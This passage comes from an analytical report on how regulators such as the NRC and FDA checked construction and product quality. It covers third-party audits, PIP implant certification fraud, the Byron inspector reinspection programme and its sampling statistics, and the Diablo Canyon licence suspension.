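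| South Texas | Gilbert-Commonwealth and three other firms | 4,000 | Design and management |
| Palo Verde | Torrey Pines Technology | 16,000 | Hardware checks and some management issues |

None of the four audits covered everything the staff thought a full audit should. The staff concluded that the NRC should set minimum standards and approve each audit plan in advance. They wanted auditors to judge the managers, the design process and the quality programme, and also to examine the finished work. If the auditors found a faulty part, they would check whether the same process had produced others.

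One argument for outside auditors was that the NRC could do few inspections itself. Each inspection by its special construction teams took about ten people and three months, and the teams did four a year. At that rate, each of the about 40 reactors under active construction would be inspected once in ten years. Auditing every plant every two years would take 20 audits a year, and the staff thought requiring companies to hire auditors would be cheaper than expanding the NRC to do the work.

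The trial was weak evidence that audits would catch failures early. The problems at Marble Hill, Midland and South Texas were already public when the auditors arrived, so nobody could tell whether the auditors would have found them unprompted. The staff had to judge what a similar audit might have found years earlier. The trial also didn't show whether auditors would be as frank with a client that could hire someone else next time, which is also uncertain in the new market for AI audits. The staff recommended that the NRC write rules on auditors' independence.

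### Which recommendations the NRC adopted

Some of the changes had begun before the study ended. By 1984 the NRC had resident inspectors at active construction sites that were more than 15 percent complete. It was also sending teams to inspect construction and design, and regularly reviewing each company's overall performance.

Other ideas reappeared in the inspection programme for the next generation of plants. Reyes (2006) explained in *Description of the Construction Inspection Program* that inspectors would check an applicant's quality assurance and detailed engineering before the NRC issued a licence. They would record satisfactory work as well as problems, and managers would periodically review all the results together. These changes fit the 1984 recommendations, although Reyes traced them to a separate review of past inspections that began in 1991.

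The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Construction at New Nuclear Facilities* (2009) confirms that the agency adopted some of the 1984 suggestions. It also finds that the NRC's system for learning from construction experience had no agreed definition of a lesson. Staff from interns to branch chiefs met to decide which issues deserved attention, and one manager said attendance depended more on who was free than on expertise.

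The two boldest proposals, a later demonstration of management ability and regular third-party audits, never became general requirements for NRC construction permits. Both came at a bad time. The NRC had no permit applications in 1984 and expected none soon, and its staff estimated that more than half the plants then under construction would be finished before an audit rule could take effect. When the NRC approved Kemmerer's new owner in 2026, it again relied on a prediction, based largely on the parent company's promise of expertise.

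### The FDA's attempt to precertify software developers

In 2017 the FDA began piloting a programme that would have gone further than the NRC staff proposed. Medical software changes much faster than most devices, and the agency hoped to spend less time on each product by first approving the company that made it. A precertified developer could have released some lower-risk software without a review and received a shorter review for the rest. The FDA would have monitored how the products performed in use.

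The FDA chose nine companies to take part from more than 100 that had shown interest. They included Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson, as well as smaller developers such as Pear Therapeutics and the non-profit Tidepool. The FDA planned to judge "organizational excellence" under five headings: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. A company could support its case with measures it already used, such as how quickly it fixed faults or responded to complaints.

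This flexibility suited companies of different sizes but made them hard to compare. A firm that fixes 95 percent of reported faults within a month may be excellent, or it may have a poor system for reporting faults. The pilot also did not establish whether companies with better scores made safer software, which the FDA needed to know.

The agency planned two levels of precertification, one for companies with a record of making health products and one for companies with little or none. A new company could therefore have qualified on its methods alone. This would have been the most useful feature for newcomers, but it had the least supporting evidence.

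Legal limits made the idea hard to test. US law requires the FDA to judge whether each device is safe and effective, and a company's general excellence cannot replace that judgement. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues questioned whether the agency had the authority to run such a programme. The FDA therefore tested its approach alongside ordinary reviews, mainly through a route for new types of lower-risk device. Approving a device by that route creates a category that competitors can also use, and the FDA could not reserve the category for precertified companies. It also could not make companies supply the extra information that the scheme needed, and the companies that volunteered had few suitable products.

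The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such a programme would need new legislation. Seven months later Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy is not evidence about the safety of Pear's software, but an approval based on an organisation's strengths can quickly go out of date when the organisation runs out of money.

### The PIP breast implants

A certified quality system can hide a dangerous product, as happened at the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Under EU law, its implants needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a government has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first certified its quality system in 1997.

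TÜV Rheinland audited that system and examined the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an approved supplier. But for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before the auditors came, PIP employees hid the containers of industrial silicone and removed traces of it from the records.

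After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured PIP implants, French government inspectors visited the factory in March 2010 and uncovered the fraud. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had received the implants. In 2013 a French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison.

The EU rules allowed TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits and test implants, but did not clearly require either. TÜV Rheinland also did not look at PIP's purchasing records, and comparing them with sales could have exposed the fraud. A factory that sells 1,000 implants, each containing 300 grams of gel, must have used at least 300 kilograms. If it bought only 75 kilograms from the approved supplier, three quarters of the gel came from somewhere else. An auditor can make this check without knowing anything about silicone, and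 a company would have to falsify its suppliers' records as well as its own to defeat it.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that a body with evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court added that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, and left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. In June 2017 Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim.

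A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the reversal in 2018. In 2021, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found the certifier negligent in separate cases, and arguments over compensation continued.

The European ruling is a defensible reading of the old law, but it gives certifiers an incentive not to check purchasing records. A certifier has to investigate once it has grounds for suspicion, and it is less likely to find any if it never looks at the records. The EU's newer medical device regulation addresses this more directly by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years, at which the certifier must also test a sample of the product.

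### Signs that predicted quality

In the reactor study, good projects differed from bad ones most clearly in whether every company had experience in its role. At least one company lacked that experience in each of the four fully studied failures, while all the companies in the three successes had it, at least during construction. Arizona Public Service, which owned Palo Verde, had never built a reactor, but it hired people who had and gave design and construction to one experienced contractor.

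This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the NRC's teams were looking at many signs at once. A sign that appeared by chance in four of the seven projects would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching the four failures exactly. The working paper mentions 20 general indicators of quality, and with 20 unrelated signs of this kind, the chance that at least one would match exactly is about 44 percent. The teams also knew which projects had failed before they began their interviews. At Diablo Canyon, the staff themselves thought that inexperience had not caused the problem.

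Palo Verde provides a better test, because the same company did well at one stage and badly at the next. For construction, Arizona Public Service had set up a separate nuclear division with experienced staff. For start-up and operation, it at first had neither a separate division nor experienced staff, and it put an executive in charge who had worked only with conventional plants. An NRC inspection later found four areas that justified enforcement action, three of which concerned start-up.

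How managers treated bad news was also informative. At some failed projects, quality staff knew about serious defects but senior managers didn't hear about them or didn't believe them. One quality manager repeatedly asked for more inspectors, but his bosses refused because colleagues elsewhere had warned them that he might try to build an "empire". At the project that resembles Vogtle, quality staff could go directly to an executive vice president. The company had completely stopped a contractor's work about six times, and the NRC team heard that it did not punish employees for raising problems.

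That project also generated 1,389 requests for design changes in the field and 463 reports of nonconforming work in under seven weeks, or almost 40 a day. The NRC team suspected a weakness in the design process, but a high count can also result from a company encouraging people to report problems. An auditor can learn little from the number without following some of the reports to see what happened next.

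St. Lucie 2 in Florida had another advantage that a regulator could have checked before construction. Its design was nearly complete because it closely resembled the plant next door, and a nine-month licensing delay gave the company time to plan the work in detail. The reactor took about six years to build, roughly half the industry average.

Several more obvious signs were unreliable. Every failed project had a written quality programme, and the NRC had approved programmes that companies then failed to carry out. A good record with conventional power plants made some utilities overconfident. Even nuclear experience could mislead. Midland's owner already had two reactors, but its main contractor had managed construction of both, and at Midland the owner took on a larger role without enough qualified staff.

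PIP's managers would also have passed some of the better tests, because they had made implants for years and knew what was going into them. Interviews about experience and attitudes can reveal incompetence, but people committing fraud will lie in them. To catch them, an auditor has to arrive unannounced, test the product and compare the company's records with those of its suppliers.

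## Inspecting records and work after the approval

Most bad construction comes from honest mistakes. A crew misreads a drawing, or an inspector with too little training accepts a poor weld, and everyone signs the records in good faith. Once a regulator has allowed construction to begin, its own inspectors have to catch such mistakes while the company can still fix them, but they have time to check only a small part of the work.

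### Four ways to check work

The quickest way for an inspector to check a weld on a cooling pipe is to read its inspection sheet. An inspector can read dozens of sheets in an hour and spot missing signatures, impossible dates or a welder whose qualification had expired. But if the company's own inspector overlooked a crack, a complete and properly signed sheet will still wrongly record the weld as sound.

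Watching the welder at work shows whether people follow the procedure and whether the company's inspector checks the joint. But it shows nothing about earlier work, and people tend to take more care when a regulator is standing beside them.

Repeating the measurement checks the hardware itself, but it is slow and sometimes impossible. Nobody can reinspect the soil under a finished building, and a tightened bolt relaxes over time, so a later reading won't match the original. A repeated check also misses the same kinds of flaws as the first one, so ten people looking at the surface of a weld will all miss a flaw inside it.

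Testing the finished system can find faults that everyone overlooked. At the Byron plant, someone had miswired a damper so that it would not have closed automatically in certain accidents. The contractor's inspector missed the error, but later testing revealed it, according to the October 1984 licensing decision published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But tests cover only the conditions that engineers can create, so a weak pipe support may pass every test and still fail in a strong earthquake.

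In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors at construction sites relied on the utilities' own evaluations and did little independent testing. A second check adds much less when it starts from the result of the first. Suppose a utility's inspector misses one defect in ten, and an NRC inspector examining the same hardware independently would miss one in five. Together they would miss only one in fifty. If the NRC inspector only reads the utility's report, the two together still miss one in ten.

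### Checking ITAAC at Vogtle Unit 3

Vogtle Unit 3 had 398 ITAAC, the pre-operation checks in its combined licence. Each time the company finished one, it sent the NRC a closure notice explaining what it had done and why the result met the criterion. The NRC staff reviewed the notices but directly inspected the work behind only some of them. They sorted the ITAAC into families of similar work, such as installing cables, and chose a sample from each family. They favoured items that mattered more to safety or that the builder was more likely to get wrong.

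A good result for the sample supports confidence in the rest of the family only if similar crews used the same procedures throughout. The sample should reveal a problem with the builder's usual way of installing cable, but it will probably miss a mistake confined to one room.

In 2021 Southern Nuclear, the company responsible for the project, had to redo a large amount of electrical work at Unit 3. That rework, rather than the routine sampling, led the NRC to send a special inspection team in June. The team found that some safety-related cables ran too close to other cables. The rules require a gap or a barrier so that one fire or electrical fault can't disable both a safety system and its backup. The team also found that the company had failed to identify such defects and enter them in its system for correcting problems. In November the NRC rated both findings as having low to moderate safety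 significance.

The findings did not automatically cancel the closure notices the company had already sent. But a notice describes the plant on the day of the check, and later rework can disturb a cable that has already passed. The company therefore had to make sure that completed ITAAC still held. The failure to record faults was the more worrying finding, because the NRC depends on the company's records to learn that an earlier result is no longer true. In August 2022 the NRC found that Unit 3 met all its acceptance criteria, which allowed the company to load fuel.

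### Byron's uncertified inspectors

In spring 1982, with the Byron plant largely built, an NRC team reviewed the training and certification records of at least a tenth of the contractors' quality staff. The team concluded that the contractors had no effective programme for judging new inspectors' abilities, documenting certification or setting the necessary qualifications, and that some inspectors and supervisors were not adequately qualified. The NRC's appeal board quoted these findings in its May 1984 decision on the case (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984).

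The team found no serious construction defects, but contractors' inspectors had been accepting safety-related work since 1976. If nobody could show that the inspectors were competent, their signatures were weak evidence that the work was sound.

The plant's owner, Commonwealth Edison, stressed the difference between qualification and certification. A certificate documents that an inspector is qualified, but a capable inspector may lack one. Its lawyers argued in the *Applicant's Additional Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (1983) that the NRC team had not identified a single unqualified inspector or deficient inspection. This appears to conflict with the team's statement that some inspectors were not adequately qualified, though the team may not have named them.

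The company first tightened the rules for inspectors still at work. Each now needed at least 40 hours of on-the-job training and had to pass a test with at least 40 questions. At Hatfield Electric, the electrical contractor, about half of the 60 to 70 inspectors had to take new tests, and at least half needed more training. John Hughes, a former Hatfield inspector, alleged that he had failed a test and retaken it within the hour with the correct answers in front of him. The company said its records showed four days between the tests, and his supervisor denied that trainees kept their corrected tests. But the company acknowledged that Hatfield used to give people the same test again. It later required different questions and a wait of at least two days for retests.

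The contractors began certifying inspectors under the tighter rules on 30 September 1982, but this did not establish whether the previous six years of inspections were reliable.

### The reinspection programme

Commonwealth Edison and the NRC staff agreed to judge the old inspectors by having properly certified people repeat some of their work. The programme covered eight contractors, which had done 93 percent of the safety-related construction. For each contractor, the company listed the inspectors in order of certification and chose every fifth name. William Forney, the NRC's resident inspector at Byron, added the first name on the list and two to four others whose qualifications he doubted.

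Reinspectors then checked the work each chosen inspector had accepted in his or her first 90 days. They could skip an item only if they could not trace it to that inspector, could not repeat the check, or would have to take the plant apart to reach it. They still had to check items that required putting up scaffolding or stripping off fireproofing.

An inspector passed if the reinspector agreed with at least 95 percent of the results on objective items, such as dimensions and materials. For the one subjective item, the appearance of welds, the pass mark was 90 percent.

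Inspectors who missed a mark were judged again on their next 90 days of work. If they failed again, reinspectors checked all their remaining work of that type, and the company enlarged the sample of inspectors for that contractor by up to half. Some inspectors who missed a mark had done no further work at Byron. The company classed them as indeterminate, kept their results in the data and tested the next person on the list.

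The programme began in February 1983, and reinspectors eventually checked more than 202,000 items. The checks took over 80,000 hours and support work, such as putting up scaffolding, took another 160,000, which together is about 120 years of work for one person.

### What the pass marks could show

A pass mark separates good inspectors from bad ones only if each inspector is tested on enough items. Suppose an inspector is right 90 percent of the time and needs 95 percent to pass. On 100 items, the inspector can make at most five mistakes, and the chance of this is about 6 percent. On 20 items, the inspector can make at most one mistake, and the chance of this is about 39 percent (12 percent for no mistakes plus 27 percent for exactly one).

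To enter the sample at Byron, inspectors normally needed at least 50 reinspectable items, or 25 if they worked for Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, the company's independent testing contractor. The same inspector would pass about 11 percent of the time on 50 items and 27 percent on 25. The second chance raises the figure for 50 items to 21 percent, if the inspector's next 90 days of work also included 50 items. For inspectors with a thousand items, the risk of passing by luck is negligible.

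A more serious weakness was that, apart from some repeated measurements, reinspectors looked only at items the original inspector had accepted, so the score depended on the builders' work as well as the inspector's. If 3 percent of items were defective, an inspector who approved everything without looking would score 97 percent and pass. Inspectors show competence by finding faults, and they have few chances to do so in a plant with few faults.

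Giving the inspectors a set of welds with known flaws would have been a better test. By 1983 this was no longer practical for many of them, because nearly all the original Hatfield inspectors had left. Only one of the five who remained was in the sample.

### Licence denied and case sent back

The licensing board reopened its hearing in August 1983, while the reinspection was under way. NRC staff testified that they could not say whether the programme would achieve its purpose until they had the results, which would then take them about three months to evaluate. They suggested that the board leave the final judgement to the staff.

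On 13 January 1984 the board instead denied the licence. It had decided seven of the eight disputed issues in the company's favour, and it had not found widespread construction defects. But it wrote that it was "not confident that such problems would have been discovered". It particularly criticised Hatfield's long record of poor quality assurance and had similar but milder concerns about Hunter Corporation, the piping contractor. The board also held that the intervenors had a right to have these questions settled at a hearing and not by the staff afterwards.

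Justice Douglas had worried in the Detroit case that nobody would refuse a licence to a finished reactor. The board refused one to Byron when it was nearly finished, but did so "without prejudice", which left the company free to try again.

The company appealed. On 7 May 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appeal board agreed that the licence could not be issued while there was real doubt about the construction. But it held that the licensing board could have denied the licence outright only if it had found that the company could not fix the problems. The licensing board had not found this, and had noted that the company was catching up. The appeal board therefore sent the case back for a hearing on the completed programme, which the company had reported on in February.

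The appeal board also reopened a question about Systems Control Corporation, which had supplied equipment to support and house electrical cables. The licensing board had found the supplier's quality programme fraudulent, but left the remedy to the NRC staff because it understood that the company would reinspect all the equipment. Some of it turned out not to have been inspected. The mistake illustrates the risk of approving an inspection plan before anyone has checked what it will cover.

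### Results and unreachable work

The new hearing took place in July and August 1984 and concentrated on Hatfield, Hunter and Pittsburgh Testing. The company called 22 witnesses and the intervenors three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing board reported these results in its October decision:

| | Hatfield | Hunter | Pittsburgh Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inspectors in the sample | 27% | 26% | 27% |
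| Share of past inspections that someone could repeat | About 80% | About 70% | Well under 50% |
| Inspectors below 95% on objective items in their first 90 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors below 90% on welds in their first 90 days | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Of the five inspectors who fell below the passing mark for welds, four had done no more work, so the company classed them as indeterminate. Their substitutes all passed. The fifth inspector, from Pittsburgh Testing, failed again on his second 90 days of work. Reinspectors then checked the rest of his accessible weld inspections and the early work of the firm's four remaining weld inspectors, all of whom passed.

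The rule on substitutes made these results look slightly better than they were. Only one inspector was counted as unqualified, but four others had fallen short of the standard and had no later work that could make up for it.

Much of the missing work at Pittsburgh Testing involved concrete and soil, which nobody could inspect again. Poorly compacted soil had caused the building at the Midland plant to sink, so the gap mattered. The company replied that the same training and certification programme had applied to inspectors of all types of work. The board also relied on company audits and NRC staff inspections during construction, which had found no significant problems in the work that could no longer be inspected.

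The programme also left out every Hatfield weld whose original inspector nobody could identify. The intervenors argued that work with poor records might also be of lower quality. The board replied that these welds could not be used to judge any particular inspector's competence, which is true. But the company also used the results as evidence about the whole plant, and leaving out these welds weakened that evidence.

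In an audit, the company handled a similar problem more cautiously. Some Hatfield weld cards did not clearly identify a weld, so the company used a computer database to match cards to components. If it found no match, it assumed the weld had never been inspected and sent someone to inspect it.

### The defects that reinspectors found

The reinspectors disagreed with the original inspectors on 3,661 of 87,783 Hatfield items, or about 4 percent, and on 793 of 73,349 Hunter items, or about 1 percent. Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed the plant, then considered whether these discrepancies mattered. Many were within the actual design limits. For example, the original tolerance for the position of a conduit hanger was 6 inches, but the reinspectors used 3 inches to catch borderline cases. The firm's engineers accepted others by judgement or after new calculations. They concluded that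 none of the discrepancies was significant to the design.

The licensing board was at first suspicious of such a perfect result. Sargent & Lundy explained that the plant had large safety margins. Designers often size a whole group of connections for the one that carries the greatest load, and the structural code adds a further margin of about two. Of 351 Hatfield welds the firm analysed in detail, 165 had lost between 10 and 100 percent of their strength and three had cracks, but in each case it calculated that the connection could still carry the load.

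For these calculations, engineers analysed only a sample of Hatfield's 1,986 discrepant welds, including 50 chosen at random, 50 that an outside inspector considered the worst and others under high stress. If the 50 random welds had been the only evidence, up to 6 percent of the whole group, or about 120 welds, could still have been significant under the rule of three. Analysing the worst and most heavily loaded welds made this much less likely. When the engineers gave a bad weld no credit, they usually assumed that its neighbours were sound unless the programme had found otherwise. The board agreed with the intervenors that this was a weakness, but thought that checking every neighbour would have made it a different programme.

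Charles Stokes, an engineer who testified for the intervenors, argued that a firm should not judge defects in a plant it had designed. On cross-examination, he could give only one example of bias, an alleged inconsistency in how two groups treated metal fatigue. The board found that each group had followed the code for its own components. Even so, an independent firm would have been a better choice, because so much depended on engineering judgement.

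Inspections requested by the NRC staff found more problems. In one type of cable support, 46 of 295 reinspected bolts were faulty, so the company retightened every bolt in supports of that type. After finding two missing conduit clamps, it checked 8,532 critical locations and found missing clamps or bolts at ten. Engineers decided that none of the ten mattered. In both cases, a bad sample led the company to check or repair the whole group, which is the main benefit of sampling hardware directly.

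### Objections to the sample

Eugene Ericksen, a statistician who testified for the intervenors, objected that the company had not drawn a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Inspectors with too few repeatable items had no chance of selection, and Forney had hand-picked others. Ericksen argued that without a probability sample, engineers had to justify their assumptions explicitly before drawing conclusions about the inspectors who were not sampled.

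He also questioned whether Forney had picked the weakest inspectors. In data on Hunter's welds, the inspectors the NRC added had a discrepancy rate of 1.5 percent (9 of 594), compared with 3.3 percent (103 of 3,134) for the rest. Adding them might therefore have made the contractor look better, but only slightly, since the combined rate was 3.0 percent. It could not have helped any other inspector pass, because each had to reach the mark individually.

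The company's statistician, Martin Frankel, accepted that the sample of inspectors was not a probability sample, but thought conclusions about the other inspectors were still possible if people with engineering knowledge could support them. The board agreed. It considered the programme an engineering exercise that used some statistics, and found that a sample of more than a quarter of the inspectors, spread over six years, was large enough.

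If most of a contractor's inspectors had been incompetent, sampling 27 percent of them would almost certainly have revealed it. If only three had been, a random sample of that size would have missed all three about 39 percent of the time. The programme was therefore good evidence against a general failure of training, but much weaker evidence that every inspector was competent.

The intervenors also pointed out that across all eight contractors, 16 percent of the sampled inspectors had missed one of the marks. The board declined to consider this figure because the other five contractors were outside the scope of the hearing and no witness had explained their data. That was procedurally reasonable, but the figure was still useful evidence about how well certification had worked across the site.

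### An untypical 90 days

Dev Kochhar, an expert on human performance from the University of Michigan, objected to the choice of the first 90 days. He testified that new inspectors are unusually attentive because the job is novel and become less careful as it grows dull. In his view, the reinspectors should have looked at work from each inspector's entire time at Byron.

The company and the NRC staff replied that poor training causes the most mistakes at the beginning, before experience can make up for it. Kochhar agreed that this was the right period for judging training. He also had little evidence for a later decline. His experiments had lasted no more than two or three hours, and he had worked mainly with assembly lines, such as one at a tyre company. From his reading, he thought the decline would probably begin within days, in which case the 90-day sample would already include it.

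The board was right to reject the claim that inspectors got steadily worse. But the programme repeated inspections from only about 11 percent of the inspectors' total work-months at Hatfield and 6 percent at Hunter. Checking a few inspectors' later work would have tested both sides' theories with little extra work.

Kochhar also worried that the reinspectors were not independent. They worked for the same contractors, knew that the original inspector had accepted the item and usually knew that inspector's name, so they might tend to see what the original inspector had seen. The board accepted that this could happen and wrote that it had never understood why the reinspectors needed the names.

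It nevertheless thought that other checks made up for the problem:

- Hunter gave its reinspectors only an identification number for the original inspector, and Pittsburgh Testing brought in people from other sites.
- Outside reviewers examined the welds that Hatfield's reinspectors had rejected and decided that 1,150 of 3,136 were acceptable, which suggests that the reinspectors were strict.
- Pittsburgh Testing repeated a random sample of the Hatfield and Hunter reinspections and usually got the same results.
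- Kavin Ward, an NRC welding expert, examined about 330 welds that the three firms had reinspected, roughly 1 percent of the total, and found no defects that the reinspectors had missed.

The outside reviewers could not have noticed leniency, because they looked only at rejected welds. Ward's check was more relevant. If he had chosen his welds at random, it would show with 95 percent confidence that reinspectors missed defects in fewer than about 1 percent of the 31,000 welds, which could still be as many as 280.

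One of the company's witnesses, John Hansel, unintentionally gave some support to Kochhar's concern. He testified that inspectors typically agree on a weld's appearance only 70 to 80 percent of the time. Hunter's reinspectors agreed with the original results on 97 percent of welds. Perhaps Hunter's welds were so good that nobody could reasonably disagree, but reinspectors who expected to agree would have produced the same figure.

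### From competent inspectors to a sound plant

On 16 October 1984 the licensing board reversed its earlier decision and authorised the licences, subject to the NRC's remaining findings. It concluded that the inspectors had been competent and that the work of Hatfield and Hunter was adequate. The company had also shown that all but one kind of Systems Control equipment was safe. The board left that last kind to the NRC staff, who were overseeing an inspection that could extend to every item.

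Cassel (1984), a lawyer for the intervenors, had drafted a decision with the opposite outcome. He argued that the programme had not overcome the earlier failures enough to show that the plant was properly built. On appeal, the intervenors no longer disputed most of the findings about competence. They mainly argued that the company still had to show that its inspectors had not missed important defects.

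The appeal board rejected this on 20 December 1984, in a ruling that Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the commissioners with *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*. The board reasoned that the original doubt had come from missing proof of the inspectors' qualifications, not from any dangerous defect they had missed. Once the company had shown that the inspectors were competent, the board could presume that they had found any defects that mattered, so it did not need to decide how much the reinspection showed about the quality of the construction.

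This reasoning fits the history of the case but relies on the weaker part of the evidence. An inspector who missed nothing important in a well-built plant may never have faced a hard test. The licensing board recognised that the more generous a plant's safety margins are, the less competent its inspectors need to be to avoid missing a significant defect. The direct evidence was stronger, because reinspectors had looked at more than 160,000 items of Hatfield and Hunter work and engineers had found nothing that reduced safety below the design requirements.

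Even that evidence does not support a precise failure rate, because the items came in clusters from a quarter of the inspectors and the programme left out much of the work that was hardest to reach. If the items had been a random sample and the engineers had analysed every discrepancy, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one significant defect in 54,000 items.

### Doubts among the NRC's own staff

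The *NRC Staff's Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision* (1984) sets out the ruling that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff wanted the licensing board to make. The staff supported the programme, but their draft also described disagreements among staff members.

In February 1984 D. W. Hayes, who headed the NRC section responsible for Byron, wrote in a memo that the programme "tells us little about the capability" of the inspectors, and he advised his colleagues not to base an argument on it. At the hearing he testified more mildly that the programme had not conclusively established that the inspectors were qualified. He said he had written the memo to stimulate discussion.

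Forney, who had raised the original problem with the inspectors' certificates, also had reservations. In August 1983 he had said the programme was meant to find out whether the contractors had used qualified inspectors. He later thought it gave a good basis for judging whether inspectors had overlooked significant safety defects, but could not show that all of them were qualified. A well-built plant with large margins might not have tested their ability, and an inspector did not need to be very good to notice a serious defect.

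The board was concerned enough to question Forney and Hayes together with two colleagues. Forney called his disagreement with the other staff "miniscule". The board concluded that he was only reluctant to overstate the results, and that a reinspection could not replace the tests and training required for a certificate. It saw no real conflict over whether inspectors could find serious defects.

Forney's distinction deserved more weight, because the appeal board later relied on the inspectors' competence to presume that the plant was sound. Forney supported the conclusion about the plant more firmly than the conclusion about the people.

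Byron's two reactors entered commercial operation in 1985 and 1987. Their long service since then is good evidence about the equipment that runs every day, but much weaker evidence about the cable supports and pipe restraints that Hatfield and Hunter installed to withstand an earthquake, because the plant has never experienced one as strong as it was designed for.

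## Suspending an approval when its basis fails

The doubts about Byron's inspectors arose before the plant had a licence, so the NRC could withhold one. At Diablo Canyon, in California, the owner reported a serious design error six days after the NRC had issued a licence. The NRC had to decide whether to stop an activity it had just permitted, and then what evidence would justify letting it resume.

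### The mirror-image error at Diablo Canyon

On 22 September 1981, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) received a licence to load fuel into Unit 1 and test it at up to 5 percent of full power. The plant stands near the Hosgri Fault, and its safety equipment has to survive a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on that fault.

Units 1 and 2 at Diablo Canyon are mirror images. The NRC chairman told a House subcommittee that engineers had used a drawing of Unit 2 to calculate how an earthquake would affect equipment in part of Unit 1's containment building (Palladino, 1983, *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns*). Even if the arithmetic is correct, such a calculation can give the wrong results for Unit 1. If a heavy fan sits on the left in one unit and on the right in the other, for example, the engineers may put the strongest supports on the wrong side.

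PG&E reported the error on 28 September and promised not to load fuel until it had resolved the problem. When it rechecked other parts of the earthquake design, it found more errors of different kinds.

NRC inspectors then visited PG&E and its earthquake consultant, Blume. NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) lists three apparent weaknesses in PG&E's quality programme. The company did not effectively control the review of design information passing to and from Blume or the distribution of Blume's results among its own design groups, and it lacked adequate quality procedures for other service contractors. A second engineer at Blume could have checked every calculation without noticing that the drawing showed the wrong unit, so someone had to check the information the two companies exchanged.

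The NRC's review had also missed the error. When a California congressman asked why, the NRC (1982) replied that its staff had examined the design criteria, models and methods. The mistakes happened when engineers entered data into the calculations, a step the staff had not explicitly reviewed. The NRC was relying on PG&E's quality programme for that step.

### The suspension and a dissent

On 19 November the NRC suspended the licence with immediate effect. It said if it had known about the problems in September, it would not have issued the licence until PG&E had resolved them. PG&E could demand a hearing, but the suspension would apply in the meantime.

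Commissioner Thomas Roberts agreed that PG&E should recheck the design but thought the suspension was unnecessary. The reactor contained no fuel, PG&E had promised in writing not to load any, and two NRC inspectors were stationed at the site. He would have added a condition to the licence or offered PG&E a hearing first.

Roberts was right that the public faced little immediate danger. But the NRC had issued the licence because it believed the design met its rules, and it no longer had grounds to. Leaving the licence in force would have meant relying on the promise of a company whose earlier assurances had just proved wrong. A binding licence condition would have been a reasonable alternative, since it could have required the same checks.

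### Choosing an independent verifier

The order covered work under earthquake-related contracts before June 1978. An independent company had to compare each contractor's quality procedures with Appendix B, trace every handover of design information and repeat a sample of calculations. It also needed rules for enlarging the sample if it found problems. A staff letter sent the same day, NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), required similar checks of other contracts and PG&E's own design work before the plant could exceed 5 percent power.

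PG&E could propose the verifier, but the NRC had to approve both the firm and its plan. California's governor and the plant's opponents had 15 days to comment on each. Roberts objected that the NRC was abdicating its duty to judge impartially by involving PG&E's adversaries. His objection seems mistaken, because the NRC still made the decision, and opponents are more likely than the owner to point out a verifier's conflicts of interest.

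In 1982 the NRC approved Teledyne Engineering Services to manage the work. Robert L. Cloud Associates checked the earthquake design, R. F. Reedy the quality programmes, and Stone & Webster the safety systems. Teledyne reported to the NRC and PG&E separately.

The verifiers, Teledyne and Cloud, were not fully independent. Their testimony for a 1983 hearing, which Zerbe (1983) sent to the commissioners in *Diablo Canyon License Suspension*, shows that both were among the 61 contractors PG&E had identified as having provided safety-related services. The programme left out their earlier work because they were now the verifiers. The NRC approved the plan knowing this, though it could have asked another firm to check that work.

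The team examined nine of the other contractors in detail. It excluded 43 because they had contributed little to the final design, and seven for other reasons, such as an earlier NRC review of their work.

### What PG&E had to redo

By June 1982 the checks had raised so many concerns about the earthquake design that PG&E decided to review all of the plant's safety-related structures, systems and components. It did this with Bechtel, a large engineering firm. Teledyne's team then checked the new work, examining about 200 packages of calculations in detail. Cloud's firm alone sent almost 1,200 written requests for information.

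The review led to extensive rebuilding. The Center for Law in the Public Interest (1983), which represented local opponents, cited testimony that more than 7,000 people were working at the site, more than ever before. The NRC's licensing director described "massive amounts of modifications". For example, workers altered the steel frame of the building that houses the fuel and strengthened parts of the containment building.

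PG&E nevertheless maintained that none of the errors would have stopped a structure or system from performing its safety function. Both accounts could be true if the modifications mainly restored safety margins that the licence required. The rebuilding also introduced new faults. According to the Center, 14 percent of the welding on the fuel building's new steel did not conform to requirements, and the verifiers' construction review missed this.

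### Was the sample too narrow?

The verifiers checked a sample of the design work unrelated to earthquakes, which PG&E did not repeat in full. They examined three safety systems (the backup water supply for cooling the reactor, the control room's ventilation and part of the electrical supply) and two sets of safety analyses. They used engineering judgement to choose a sample that would cover PG&E's different design groups.

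The Center wanted a complete recheck. PG&E had conceded that before 1978 it set the same quality requirements for earthquake design and other design work. Teledyne's manager had also said in October 1982 that checks of the other work were producing about as many significant items as the earthquake checks.

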